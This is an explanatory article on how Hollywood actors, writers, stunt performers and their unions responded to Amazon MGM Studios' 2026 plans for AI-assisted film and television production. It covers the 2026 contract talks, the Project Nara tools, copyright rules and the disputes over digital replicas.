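# How Hollywood's actors, writers, stunt performers and unions responded to Amazon MGM Studios' AI production plans

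## Amazon's February 2026 announcement and the unions it concerns

Amazon MGM Studios, Amazon's film and television company, makes films for cinemas and series for the Prime Video streaming service. In February 2026, Amazon announced that the studio's AI Studio unit was building artificial-intelligence tools to make films and series faster and at lower cost. Amazon argued that the tools would let it finance more work and that people would stay involved at every stage. Many actors, writers and stunt performers feared losing their jobs and control over their work, faces and voices. Others in the industry, including union negotiators, were ready to accept AI under negotiated rules on consent and pay. Amazon employs most of these workers under union contracts, several of which came up for renewal in the months after the announcement.

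### What Reuters reported

The plan became public on 4 February 2026 in a Reuters exclusive, *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026). Albert Cheng, the head of AI Studio, was the only person who spoke for Amazon by name. He had been Amazon's US vice-president for Prime Video until the previous summer. On 29 August 2025, *Amazon Prime Video VP Albert Cheng shifts to role with AI content* (Walsh, 2025) reported his move to a job centred on AI. AI Studio dates from the same month, according to the full Reuters report, which the Philippine news site Interaksyon carried under the same title (2026).

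Cheng called the unit a "startup" and said it followed the "two pizza team" rule of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, that a team should be small enough to feed with two pizzas. Most of its members were product engineers and scientists, with a smaller group from the creative and business sides. Amazon planned a closed beta, a trial open only to invited users, for March 2026 and expected to have results to share by May. The producers Robert Stromberg and Kunal Nayyar, with their companies, were already working with the unit as outside partners, as was Colin Brady, a former animator at Pixar and the effects house ILM.

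In its report on the plan, Reuters noted that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, including some at Prime Video, and had cited the successes of AI as one reason. Because these were corporate jobs, the figure does not measure AI's effect on work on film sets or in writers' rooms.

Reuters quoted no union, actor or writer on the plan itself. It reported that Emily Blunt and other well-known actors feared AI would make their jobs obsolete, but that fear concerned AI in general and an AI-made "actress" named Tilly Norwood in particular. The Independent ran a near-identical text as *Amazon will use AI to speed up TV and film production*, with a headline that continued "despite outcry". The outcry in the article was the same general fear of AI, not a response to Amazon's plan.

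Amazon set out its plans five days before the actors' union SAG-AFTRA opened contract talks with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) records that the talks began on 9 February. The timing mattered because the rules for AI were among the subjects to be negotiated. Reuters did not mention the talks, and the closeness of the dates is no evidence that Amazon timed its announcement with them in mind.

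### The terms in dispute

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or sound using patterns learned from existing works. For example, it can turn the typed words "a walled city at dawn" into a few seconds of video.

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. A production might scan an actor during filming and later use the scan to build a shot that the actor never performed. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, classifies replicas by origin. An "employment-based" replica is made through the performer's work on a particular film or series, while an "independently created" one is made without such work and appears in a production on which the performer is not otherwise working. Background actors, often called extras, have their own category.

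A synthetic is an AI-made figure that passes for a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. Tilly Norwood is the best-known example. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* similarly defines the term as a performer that is created entirely by generative AI and replicates no specific person.

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* quotes an interview in which Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, saw "very little distinction" in capability between a replica and a synthetic. The difference that matters to the union is that only a replica represents a real performer, who can refuse consent and whom the producer has to pay.

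Amazon wanted tools for pre-production (work before filming, such as drawing storyboards to plan each shot) and post-production (work after filming, such as editing and visual effects). Its example was the battle scenes in the second season of *House of David*, a biblical series, for which the director Jon Erwin combined AI-made images with live-action footage.

### The unions and the companies across the table

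Several unions represent Hollywood's workers. SAG-AFTRA, formed in 2012 when two performers' unions merged, represents screen actors, background actors and stunt performers, along with people in broadcasting and music. Its film and television contract also covers stunt coordinators, who plan and supervise stunts.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) is two unions, WGA West and WGA East, that bargain together. They represent writers in film, television, cable, digital media and broadcast news, according to the WGA (2026) notice on its latest contract. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors, assistant directors and unit production managers, who manage budgets and schedules.

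Most film crew members, including camera operators, editors, costumers and set builders, belong to IATSE, the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees. The Animation Guild, an IATSE local in the Los Angeles area, represents animators, storyboard artists, designers and many cartoon writers. Amazon promised to keep writers, directors, actors and character designers involved, and many character designers in animation belong to the Animation Guild. IATSE and the Animation Guild signed three-year contracts in 2024 that run until the summer of 2027, so neither had a general contract to renegotiate in 2026.

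All of these unions negotiate with the AMPTP, which Fortune (2026) describes as the negotiator for a coalition of major studios, streamers and production companies. The AMPTP, which makes no films itself, signs each contract on behalf of a list of companies, and those companies then owe the contract's pay and conditions to the people they hire. The terms are minimums. The writers' contract, for example, leaves in place any individual deal that is better for the writer.

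Agreements covering Hollywood's writers, directors and actors all list three Amazon companies: Amazon Studios LLC, Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Pictures Inc. and MGM Television Entertainment Inc. Amazon acquired MGM in 2022 (Amazon, 2026). For the writers, the three companies appear in an exhibit to the memorandum of 4 April 2026, which lists the companies that the AMPTP signed for (WGA, 2026). The directors' contract lists them twice, once for the guild's basic agreement and once for its agreement on live and taped television (AMPTP, 2026). For the actors, an exhibit to SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) lists all three among the producers that must report foreign and domestic income separately by set deadlines.

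AI Studio does not appear on any of the writers' and directors' signatory lists. Since the unit works within Amazon MGM Studios, the contracts apply to its tools through the companies that hire people for each film or series. If the company making a production had not signed a contract, Amazon's signature alone would not settle which rules applied.

The writers' and actors' 2023 contracts were still in force when Reuters published its report. The writers' contract ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June, so the beta Amazon planned for March fell under the 2023 terms.

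### Why writers and actors struck in 2023

Those older contracts had ended two long strikes. The writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days. SAG-AFTRA negotiated from 7 June to 12 July without reaching a deal (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). It issued its strike order on 13 July and suspended it on 9 November. Both unions were on strike together for more than ten weeks, and nearly all production stopped. Pay was a large part of the dispute, above all residuals, the payments that writers and actors receive when a company shows their work again. Streaming had weakened the link between residuals and a show's success. Most of the residuals formula in the memorandum that SAG-AFTRA signed predates the strike. It gives an actor on a high-budget streaming series a share of the original pay, up to a ceiling. The share falls from 45 per cent for the first year to 1.5 per cent after the twelfth,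 and a further factor adjusts it for the service's number of subscribers. The formula does not include the number of viewers, so a hit earned its cast no more than a failure on the same service.

AI was the newer grievance. ABC7's *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative labor deal with major studios* (2026) lists protection against AI and better pay as aims of both strikes. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months before the writers walked out, and suddenly anyone could try using a machine to draft a scene. The WGA asked for a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts and on training AI with its members' work. The AMPTP refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead, which many writers took as a sign that the studios wanted to remain free to use AI. The actors' dispute over AI was about scanning. On the day of the strike order, Crabtree-Ireland said the studios had proposed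 to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever without further consent. The AMPTP called this false and said its proposal limited the use of a scan to the film for which the actor had been hired. The two sides never agreed on what the studios had proposed, but the accusation gave performers at every level a concrete example of what they might lose.

### From August 2025 to December 2026

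The 2026 negotiations, by contrast, led to no strikes. The writers reached a tentative deal in less than a month, according to Ulaby (2026) in *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*. John August, who helped lead the writers' negotiating committee, partly credited the studios, which "came ready to talk on day one", as quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement*. Members also showed less interest, with 4,738 writers voting on the new contract, compared with about 9,000 in 2023, according to Screen Daily.

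- August 2025: Amazon launches AI Studio and moves Cheng to AI work.
- September 2025: Tilly Norwood sets off a public argument about AI performers.
- October 2025: Amazon begins the corporate job cuts that reach about 30,000 by February.
- 4 February 2026: Reuters reports Amazon's plan.
- 9 February 2026: SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP open contract talks.
- March 2026: Amazon's planned date for the closed beta.
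- 15 March 2026: The actors' talks pause so that the AMPTP can bargain with the writers.
- 4 April 2026: The WGA and the AMPTP reach a tentative deal.
- 24 April 2026: WGA members ratify it with 90.38 per cent in favour.
- 27 April 2026: The actors' talks resume.
- 2 May 2026: SAG-AFTRA reaches a tentative deal, and the writers' new contract begins, to run until 1 May 2030.
- May 2026: The month by which Amazon expected to have results from the beta.
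- 11 May 2026: The directors open their talks.
- 4 June 2026: SAG-AFTRA announces ratification, with 91.42 per cent in favour on a turnout of 19.25 per cent.
- 19 June 2026: Knapp (2026), in *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie*, reports that the studio has given up *Artificial*, a film about the head of OpenAI, months after Amazon invested $50 billion in that company.
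- 26 June 2026: The DGA (2026) announces that its members have ratified a four-year contract.
- 1 July 2026: The actors' new contract begins, to run until 30 June 2030.
- 27 October 2026: Barmack (2026), in *Amazon Has TV’s First Fully AI-Made Series. There’s No Going Back*, reports on an Amazon series made wholly with AI.
- 18 November 2026: Amazon states that it has doubled its investment in cast and crew since it acquired MGM.

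## Amazon's case that AI speeds the work and people stay in charge

Cheng told Reuters that film and television productions cost so much that a studio struggles to make more of them or to "take great risk". In *Amazon's AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood*, he predicted to Masunaga that AI would cut the cost of a show by at least half. Amazon argues that it could then make more programmes with the same money, back stranger ideas and hear from "a lot more voices".

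A big series such as *Fallout*, which Amazon adapted from a video game, takes 24 months to produce, and many viewers lose interest before the next season. Cheng called gaps of that length uneconomic at NATPE, a television industry event, in early 2026, according to Broadcast's *Albert Cheng-led division is paying up to £135,000 per year*. Faster production would bring out each new season while people still remembered the previous one.

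Cheng said at NATPE that AI is "very good at mimicking" but does not replace human creativity. In Cheng's account, AI cannot make decisions, so good work still needs people to make the creative decisions, and experienced people become more valuable once they have the tools.

### What Amazon has promised

Nearly all of Amazon's assurances come from Cheng, who gave them in interviews, at industry events and online in the first half of 2026.

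- 4 February 2026: Amazon said that writers, directors, actors and character designers would take part at every stage of production. Cheng told Reuters that AI "can accelerate, but it won't replace" what people bring to the work.
- 4 February 2026: Cheng told Reuters it was essential that other AI models not absorb the material that creators made with Amazon's tools.
- February 2026: Cheng described AI at NATPE as "an enhancement not a replacement" for people on both sides of the camera.
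- February 2026: MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon’s AI Push Moves into Hollywood’s Production Pipeline* quoted a LinkedIn post in which Cheng called for "human-centered" AI, with artists helping to drive every aspect of the storytelling.
- 18 March 2026: Cheng endorsed a "creator in the loop" model in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement*. Under this model AI runs through the whole workflow but people make the decisions. "We'll always use human writers, actors, directors, heads of departments," Cheng said.
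- Late May 2026: Cheng said that human actors and voice talent were involved in all three animated series that Amazon had ordered through its GenAI Creators' Fund, according to The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform*.
- Early June 2026: Cheng told Masunaga that "people are still responsible for the output".

Amazon's recruitment partly fits this account. Broadcast found the company advertising for creative executives to run live-action projects made with generative AI, at salaries of up to $183,900. Applicants needed at least five years' experience as a creative executive and "advanced mastery" of the AI techniques. Amazon evidently wants experienced people in charge of such projects, but the advertisement doesn't indicate how many artists or performers would work under them.

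The assurance about other AI models is narrower than it may sound. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that such material will not enter other models, but Cheng had told Reuters only that preventing this was essential to making AI Studio work, which is an aim. The assurance also covers only other companies' models and does not stop Amazon from training its own. Project Nara includes models that Amazon trained on Amazon MGM Studios' existing intellectual property, according to TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund*. The assurance therefore does not protect writers and actors whose past work is part of that property from Amazon's own use of it.

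Cheng said at NATPE that the goal was for audiences not to be able to tell AI-generated images from others. Cheng also did not promise to tell viewers which were which.

### What the tools do

Cheng said creators often complain that AI "will not do what you want it to do", The Decoder reported. Developers built the current video generators for social media, where a striking clip is enough, but a film director needs a particular actor in a particular costume, lit to match the previous shot. Cheng called this gap "the last mile". AI Studio's tools are meant to close it and are used at several points in a production.

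Amazon uses AI to map scenes before filming, according to Axios. Film-makers have long done this with storyboards and rough animation. An AI-generated version lets a director try out the action and camera positions before anyone pays for a set.

The next problem is keeping a character looking the same from shot to shot. A video generator that makes each clip separately may change a face or a suit of armour between a wide shot and a close-up. Project Nara combines video models from other companies with Amazon's own and sends each task to the model that suits it best. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, track the creative decisions already made. Amazon says the combination also smooths movement and keeps details consistent between shots, which no single model can do alone.

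A link from the camera to the cloud preserves the data recorded on set. Cheng told Axios that a crew can shoot something and see "near-final visuals the same day". With traditional effects, a director may wait weeks or months to learn that a shot does not work, and by then the actors have left. If the crew sees the problem the same day, they can film the shot again.

For finishing work, Nara connects to software that studios already use: Maya and Blender for 3D animation, Nuke for combining layers of an image, Unreal Engine for digital environments, and Adobe's editing and design programs. This matters to the claim that people stay in charge, because artists can open a generated shot in a familiar program and correct it by hand. Without the connection, they could do little more than accept the shot or ask for another.

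Nara also records how each piece of material was made, including what people contributed. Amazon calls this provenance tracking, and its main use is in copyright.

These descriptions come from Amazon. Results from the beta were due in late May, when Amazon announced the fund and the three series, but TV Technology's account of the announcement contains no measurements of time or money saved. The closest thing to a result was the time the teams had to make their trial films, which was five weeks according to The Decoder and eight according to Masunaga.

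Amazon has mostly talked about tools for preparing and finishing a production, but Cheng's job is broader. CAPE's short professional profile, *Albert Cheng*, says it covers how stories are "developed, produced, and experienced", and writers do most of their work during development.

### Where Project Nara stands

Nara was still in beta in early June 2026, according to Masunaga, who gave the latest public account of its status. Only Amazon MGM Studios and the creators it selects for the fund may use it, as TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders* also reported. Outside film-makers cannot buy it, so they cannot test Amazon's description of it. The three animated series had no release dates when Amazon announced them.

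Prime Video released an AI-generated series, the two-episode melodrama *Castle Walls*, in October 2026, but a Turkish company, Ay Yapım, produced it. Barmack describes AI as "doing much of the visual work", although the article's headline calls the series "fully AI-made". Amazon did not name Ay Yapım among the fund's creators in May, and the release is not evidence of how far Nara has progressed.

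### How "House of David" used AI

Amazon's main example of the method, the second season of *House of David*, predates Nara. The season came out on 5 October 2025, according to Vu Technologies (2025), a studio technology company that worked on it. By Masunaga's dating, AI Studio began work on Nara at about that time. Jon Erwin, the series' creator and showrunner, used tools from other companies, including Runway, Luma, Google and Adobe. The season is therefore evidence of what a film-maker can do with generative AI, but only indirect evidence of what Amazon's own toolkit can do.

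Erwin wanted battles on the scale of the biblical text, which he described as having 100,000 people on each side, but he could not afford to stage them. Instead, he filmed real actors with a real camera and generated much of what surrounded them. In an interview with *Wired*, which TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2* summarised, he compared the filmed performance to the hand inside a puppet and the digital world to the puppet.

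The team combined AI image generators, video generators and "up-res" tools, which raise the resolution of generated video because it is often too coarse for a large screen. Vu Technologies says the production used one of the video generators, Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, to turn still images into video. Editors cut the results together with the live-action footage. Erwin told *Wired* that the team ended up with 10 to 15 core tools. Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* puts the number at 30, including traditional software.

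AI also enlarged the crowds to thousands of people. The production had filmed the first season entirely in Greece, but now shot some scenes in Los Angeles in front of an LED wall, a giant screen that displays the background.

TheWrap puts the number of AI shots in the second season at 350 to 400, Miami Herald at 400, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East at about 350. *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, from UBC's Allard School of Law, cites a video in which Erwin discusses 73 AI shots out of 850 effects shots in the first season, or about 9 per cent. The number of AI shots thus rose roughly fivefold, but without a total, their share of the second season's effects shots is unknown.

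The savings are harder to measure. Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season, told the *Miami Herald* that each episode cost less than $5 million, while studios had thought the show needed $12 million to $15 million. The higher figure is an estimate for a version that nobody made. Erwin declined to disclose the budgets but told *Wired* that the AI shots cost a "minuscule" amount compared with traditional effects. That is plausible for individual shots, but it doesn't show how much the whole season saved.

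Erwin's next production for Amazon comes closer to the same-day effects Cheng described. *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part prequel starring Ben Kingsley, took one week to film on a Los Angeles soundstage with a crew of 100. Editors and AI artists received footage within minutes and showed nearly finished sequences to the director and cast. For the parting of the Red Sea, the team used models from Luma and the Chinese company Kling AI to generate 18 versions of the water in less than an hour. The team also projected a tidal wave onto a screen around Kingsley so he could react to it.

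### Why film-makers worked with Amazon

Erwin has explained his reasons more fully than Amazon's other partners. When he first pitched *House of David*, he was "told to just come up with a smaller idea", but AI let him keep the large one. He also argues that high costs threaten more jobs than AI does, because a studio that cannot afford a production employs nobody on it. When asked about the extras whom AI-generated crowds displace, he replied that *Moses* would never have existed without AI.

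That reply is weaker for the second season of *House of David*. Amazon had renewed the series soon after it reached the top of Prime Video's chart, so the second season would probably have been made without AI, though perhaps with smaller battles or more extras.

"The line in the sand for me is replacing an actor," Erwin told the Miami Herald. He kept AI away from Kingsley's performance because of the fine detail in a human face. His limit still allowed him to use AI to make Kingsley look younger and to add hundreds of background actors to a set that held only 20.

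Erwin also has a business interest in the method, though that does not make his account of his own productions false. In April 2026 he launched Innovative Dreams, which sells AI-assisted production services to other studios and is backed by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services. Luma (2026), its technology partner, presented the venture as a way to bring film-making back to Los Angeles and give more time to human performance.

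The motives of Stromberg, Nayyar and Brady, the partners Amazon named in February, are much less clear. Stromberg directed *Maleficent* and Nayyar acted in *The Big Bang Theory*. Reuters reported that AI Studio was working with all three to explore the tools and how best to use them, but it quoted none of them. Their participation shows that people with long experience in the industry were willing to try the tools, but not that they shared Amazon's view of what AI would do to jobs.

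Jorge Gutierrez, an animation director who joined the programme through the GenAI Creators' Fund, said on stage at the AI on the Lot conference in May 2026 that "the secret sauce is humans," according to Creative Tech Orbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*. He wanted to show artists directing the new technology. Within days he left the programme and apologised to those he had upset.

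### The copyright argument

Cheng also has a commercial reason for keeping people involved. "In order for us to protect copyright, we need to have human inputs," he told Axios, and he said this applied to every part of the creative process. Without copyright, a studio could not stop a rival from streaming its film, adapting it or selling T-shirts of its characters without paying.

US copyright law protects only works authored by humans. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the rule by trying to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author, and the US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later, shortly before Axios published its interview with Cheng.

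Because Thaler had named no human author, the court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. The Copyright Office addressed that question in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to count as the author of the output. People can still hold copyright in their own work that remains visible in the output, in a creative arrangement of AI-made pieces, and in creative changes they make to those pieces. The Office judges each case on its facts.

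This explains why Amazon wants a record of how its material was made. Applicants for copyright registration must disclose AI-made content and exclude any substantial amount of it from their claim. A log of what people drew, chose and altered would help Amazon show which parts it owns. At AI on the Lot, Cheng said that Nara tracks human input so that Amazon can copyright the content and make money from it, according to Creative Tech Orbit.

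Copyright gives Amazon a real incentive to keep people involved, but a weaker one than Cheng suggested. According to the Copyright Office's report, a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds can have copyright as a whole, even if those parts have none by themselves. Amazon therefore does not need human input in every part of a production. It has most reason to want human authorship in things it may sell separately, such as a leading character who could appear in sequels and toys, and little reason to want it in the soldiers at the back of a battle. A human script, direction and editing would do much to protect *House of David*, however Erwin filled the battlefield. The copyright rule therefore gives the least help to background actors and effects artists, whose work AI replaced or reduced in such scenes.

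Copyright law also doesn't require a studio to employ a minimum number of people on a film or pay them a set rate. A small team could supply all the human creativity the law requires, and if its members were employees, the studio would normally own the copyright.

### What anyone could enforce

If Amazon made a film with no human authors, it would risk losing copyright protection for the film, but the designers and actors it had not hired would gain no claim against the company. Amazon's other assurances give workers no claim either, since a remark to a reporter does not usually create a contract with them.

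| Assurance | The least that would satisfy it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, directors, actors and designers at every stage | A few people in each role, with no set hours or pay | Nobody, on the strength of the interviews; unions can enforce whatever their contracts require |
| "Creator in the loop" | A person who approves what the software produces | Nobody, unless a creator's own contract grants a right of approval |
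| Other AI models do not absorb the material | Terms that forbid Amazon's suppliers to train on it | Amazon, against a supplier that broke such terms |
| Human actors and voice talent in the three animated series | Some human performers in each series | The performers, as far as their contracts go |

It is also unclear whether the assurances cover programmes that Amazon buys as well as those it makes. Cheng told Axios whom "we" will always use, but "we" may not include outside suppliers. Prime Video carries both kinds of programme, and alongside *Castle Walls* it has acquired an AI-generated film spun off from *Çukur*, a crime series by the same Turkish company. An interview cannot settle whether the assurances bind such suppliers, though a contract could.

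## What actors, writers and stunt performers object to

Nobody outside Amazon can enforce most of what Cheng promised, so performers and writers have to decide how far to trust those promises. Much of their public alarm is about AI in general or other companies' products. SAG-AFTRA, the WGA and IATSE appear to have made no public statement on the Reuters report of 4 February 2026. SAG-AFTRA may have kept quiet because it was five days away from opening contract talks, and its silence does not mean that its members approved.

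Journalists illustrated the reaction with remarks and events from before the plan. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Plans to Use AI to Slash Film Production Times* set Cheng's assurances beside Emily Blunt's fears, the AI character Tilly Norwood and the 2023 strikes. Two protests concerned Amazon directly. Voice actors objected to AI-generated dubs on Prime Video in November 2025, and Nicolas Cage objected to an AI waiver in October 2026.

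### Tilly Norwood and the fear of replacement

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated character that looks like a young woman. Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch actress, comedian and producer, created it through Xicoia, an offshoot of her British production company Particle6. It first appeared in a short teaser video in July 2025, according to Sobhanian's *Tilly Norwood*. The row began two months later, when Van der Velden suggested at a summit in Zurich that an agency might sign the character "in the coming months", as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* reported. An agency that signed Norwood would be putting software forward for work that its human clients also wanted.

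Van der Velden spoke of "stars who never tire, never age", and the entertainment news site The Beat reported that Xicoia planned more than 40 of them.

Blunt made her much-quoted comment that week on a *Variety* podcast, where she read out a headline about Norwood and called the news "really scary", according to The Express Tribune's *Emily Blunt says AI actress Tilly Norwood is ‘really scary’* (2025). She was reacting to another company's character, four months before Amazon's plan became public. Melissa Barrera, Simu Liu, Mara Wilson and other actors also spoke out at the time.

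SAG-AFTRA, which had about 160,000 members according to Fortune (2025), replied on 30 September 2025. The union said Norwood was "not an actor" but a character from a computer program "trained on the work of countless professional performers — without permission or compensation". It said Norwood had no life experience or emotion, and that audiences were not interested in such material. It accused Norwood's makers of "using stolen performances to put actors out of work" and reminded producers who had signed its contract that they must notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer. The union's president, Sean Astin, called Norwood "an artificially intelligent construct" in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2025).

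The complaint about training is the strongest part of the union's case because it does not depend on how well Norwood performs. It is also hard to prove. The statement did not identify any performance that the program was trained on, and performers rarely can, because few AI companies publish lists of their training material.

The claim about audiences is hard to reconcile with the claim about jobs, because producers would gain little by casting synthetic performers if viewers had no interest in them. Both claims can be true only where viewers do not notice or do not care, which is more likely in a crowd than in a leading role. Norwood was not close to a leading role in the autumn of 2025. Michigan Public noted that the character had appeared only on social media, delivering monologues to the camera, and that it was unclear whether it could play a scene with anyone else.

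Van der Velden answered that Norwood "represents experimentation, not substitution" and compared AI to a new paintbrush, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025). In an Instagram post with the comments turned off, she said she hoped people would accept AI as another art form alongside theatre and painting. In CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, she argued that the character made work for creative people and took none from actors. The two sides were partly counting different jobs. A synthetic performer creates work for designers, writers and technicians, but that doesn't help the actress who would otherwise have had the part.

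In July 2026 Particle6 announced a feature film, *Misaligned*, with Norwood in the lead. Nordqvist (2026), in *Will Hollywood's next movie star be AI?*, saw it as a test of whether audiences would pay to watch a performer with no life outside the software. The film will also test the union's claim that audiences are not interested.

Norwood is poor evidence of what Amazon intends, since Cheng has said that the company will always use human actors. The union's objection to training is more relevant to Amazon because Project Nara uses video models from other companies. If any of those models were trained on films without the performers' permission, the objection would apply to a production made with them even if every face on screen were real.

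Steven Spielberg made a distinction similar to the union's at the SXSW festival in Texas in March 2026. Speaking about AI generally rather than Amazon, he said, "I am not for AI if it replaces a creative individual," but accepted that it was useful "in many disciplines", Axios reported.

### Nicolas Cage and the "Spider-Noir" waiver

Nicolas Cage eventually criticised Amazon by name. On 10 October 2026, he disclosed that he had refused to sign an AI waiver for *Spider-Noir*, his Prime Video series about a version of Spider-Man. He said he would "probably" not work with Amazon again (Ray, 2026, *Nicolas Cage Says He 'Probably' Won't Work With Amazon Again*). Speaking on a panel, Cage called Amazon "a very AI-friendly company" and cited its $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Slashdot's *Nicolas Cage Didn't Sign Amazon's AI Waiver For 'Spider-Noir'. Series Cancelled* (2026) repeats these remarks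 from *Variety*. Cage described himself as "not an AI-friendly actor" (Schlosser, 2026, *‘I am not an AI-friendly actor’*).

Cage's refusal to sign the waiver does not establish that the series was canceled because of it, though a reader could easily infer that from Slashdot's headline, which mentioned both. Streaming services often cancel series after one season for reasons unrelated to the star's contract.

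Cage had worried about this production from the start. In 2024 he cut short an interview with *The New Yorker* because he had to have his body scanned for the series and then again for a film. He thought the purpose was to match his eye colour, but he was not sure. "They're just going to steal my body and do whatever they want," he said, according to the film site ScreenCrush, adding that he was "terrified" of AI. Stunt performers had complained a year earlier about the same problem, agreeing to scans without a clear idea of how they would be used.

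The importance of Cage's refusal depends on which right Amazon wanted him to waive. Permission to retouch a costume would matter little, but permission to generate new scenes with his face, or to train a model on his performance, would confirm much of what actors fear. Outsiders cannot tell which it was without seeing the text. Cage was also in a position to refuse, whereas an unknown actor might sign the same waiver to keep the part.

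### Writers, and the week of Seedance 2.0

The best-known remark by a writer came a week after the Reuters report and was not about Amazon. On 11 February 2026 the Irish director Ruairí Robinson posted a short video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop in a ruined city. Neither actor had taken part. Robinson made the video with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. He said he used a two-line prompt, according to the technology site TechSpot.

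Rhett Reese, who wrote the *Deadpool* films, replied: "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." He was responding to Robinson's clip, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates*. Reese also predicted that "in next to no time" one person at a computer would be able to make a film "indistinguishable from what Hollywood now releases". A student columnist agreed in The Observer's *It’s over for Hollywood* (2026), and thought lawsuits and the industry's inertia would only delay the change.

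The timing made the clip more alarming. Readers had just learned that a major studio was building AI tools, and SAG-AFTRA had opened its contract talks two days before Robinson's post. Cheng had described AI as a tool for professionals and said existing generators did not give film-makers enough control. Now anyone with a phone could watch two stars fight in a clip made without a cast, stunt team or crew, and so without nearly all the people Amazon had promised to keep involved.

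Reese's fear also went beyond the one Amazon had tried to calm. Amazon argued that cheaper production would let a studio make more films, but Reese imagined production so cheap that people might not need a studio at all. Amazon could then keep every promise to its writers and still lose the audience that pays their wages. The "us" in his post could well mean all of Hollywood, including executives.

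The clip of a striking fight was weaker evidence than it looked that one person at a computer could make a feature film. Seedance 2.0 produced at most 15 seconds at a time, so a 90-minute film would take at least 360 clips. Faces, clothes and light would have to match across them, and the story would have to hold people's attention. By October 2026 Prime Video was streaming *Castle Walls*, which used AI for much of its visual work, but a production company had made it, not one person.

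For a few days the unions and the studios were on the same side against ByteDance. The Motion Picture Association, the major studios' trade body, which Amazon joined in 2024, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale". On 13 February SAG-AFTRA said it stood with the studios, and it objected in particular to the use of its members' voices and likenesses. Two days later ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. The tool was available only in China at the time, but according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, the company later added it to its video-editing app CapCut for paying users in several regions, including the United States.

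The Writers Guild's settled objection is to the use of scripts to train AI, and it predates both events. In 2025 Written By, the guild's magazine, called this an "unprecedented theft". Writers could do little to stop it because the companies that hire them usually own the copyright in what they write, so the guild urged the heads of the major studios to "come off the sidelines" and defend their property.

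That argument works against an outside AI company but is harder to use against Amazon, which trained some of Nara's models on Amazon MGM Studios' existing property. An owner does not steal a script by training on it, so writers who object have to argue that they deserve a share of any value the model draws from their work. The guild has spent years making that argument about reruns and streaming, and it has to win this kind of pay in a contract.

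The guild had met each major studio separately, as its 2023 contract required, and by the time of the article had seen no evidence that studios were using AI to generate written material or giving writers such material to work on. The article appeared before Amazon's announcement, so it does not cover Nara. It suggests that writers were objecting to something they expected studios to do but had not yet seen.

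### Stunt performers and background actors

Battles, falls and crowds are among the first shots that AI can supply. The figures are often small, fast-moving and silent, so viewers may not notice flaws that would ruin a close-up. Viewers also do not need to recognise the same soldier in the next shot, so AI does not have to keep his appearance consistent, which is difficult with leading characters. These scenes are expensive to film because every extra needs a costume, meals and a day's pay, and every fall needs rehearsal and safety staff. Amazon's showpiece, *House of David*, used AI for this kind of scene.

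The fullest account of stunt performers' fears is a report by the news agency AFP from August 2023, during the actors' strike, which Arab News ran as *Rise of the machines* (2023). Performers at that time had to submit to 3D body scans on set and often did not learn what the studio would do with the results, according to the report. "It's really a scary time right now," said Freddy Bouciegues, a stunt coordinator whose credits include *Free Guy* and *Terminator: Dark Fate*.

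He worried most about "nondescript" stunt performers, such as the pedestrians who jump clear of a speeding car. A producer might decide not to bring "these 10 guys in" and instead add them afterwards with AI and visual effects. Newcomers can gain experience in these small jobs, so losing them could also affect people who would later have doubled for a star.

Neill Blomkamp, who directed *District 9* and *Gran Turismo*, told AFP that the scans were only the beginning. He predicted that within six or twelve months AI would generate lifelike footage of a high-speed crash from a director's instructions alone. Then "you get rid of stunts, and you get rid of cameras". Film-makers were still using stunts and cameras two years later, so his timetable was too short, but Robinson's fight scene of February 2026 came close to what he had described.

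What could protect these workers depends heavily on whether a studio reuses their scans or generates new footage. A stunt performer can demand a say and payment before a studio reuses a scan. But a crowd generated from a written prompt may not contain anyone's scan, in which case performers lose the work and have no likeness to defend.

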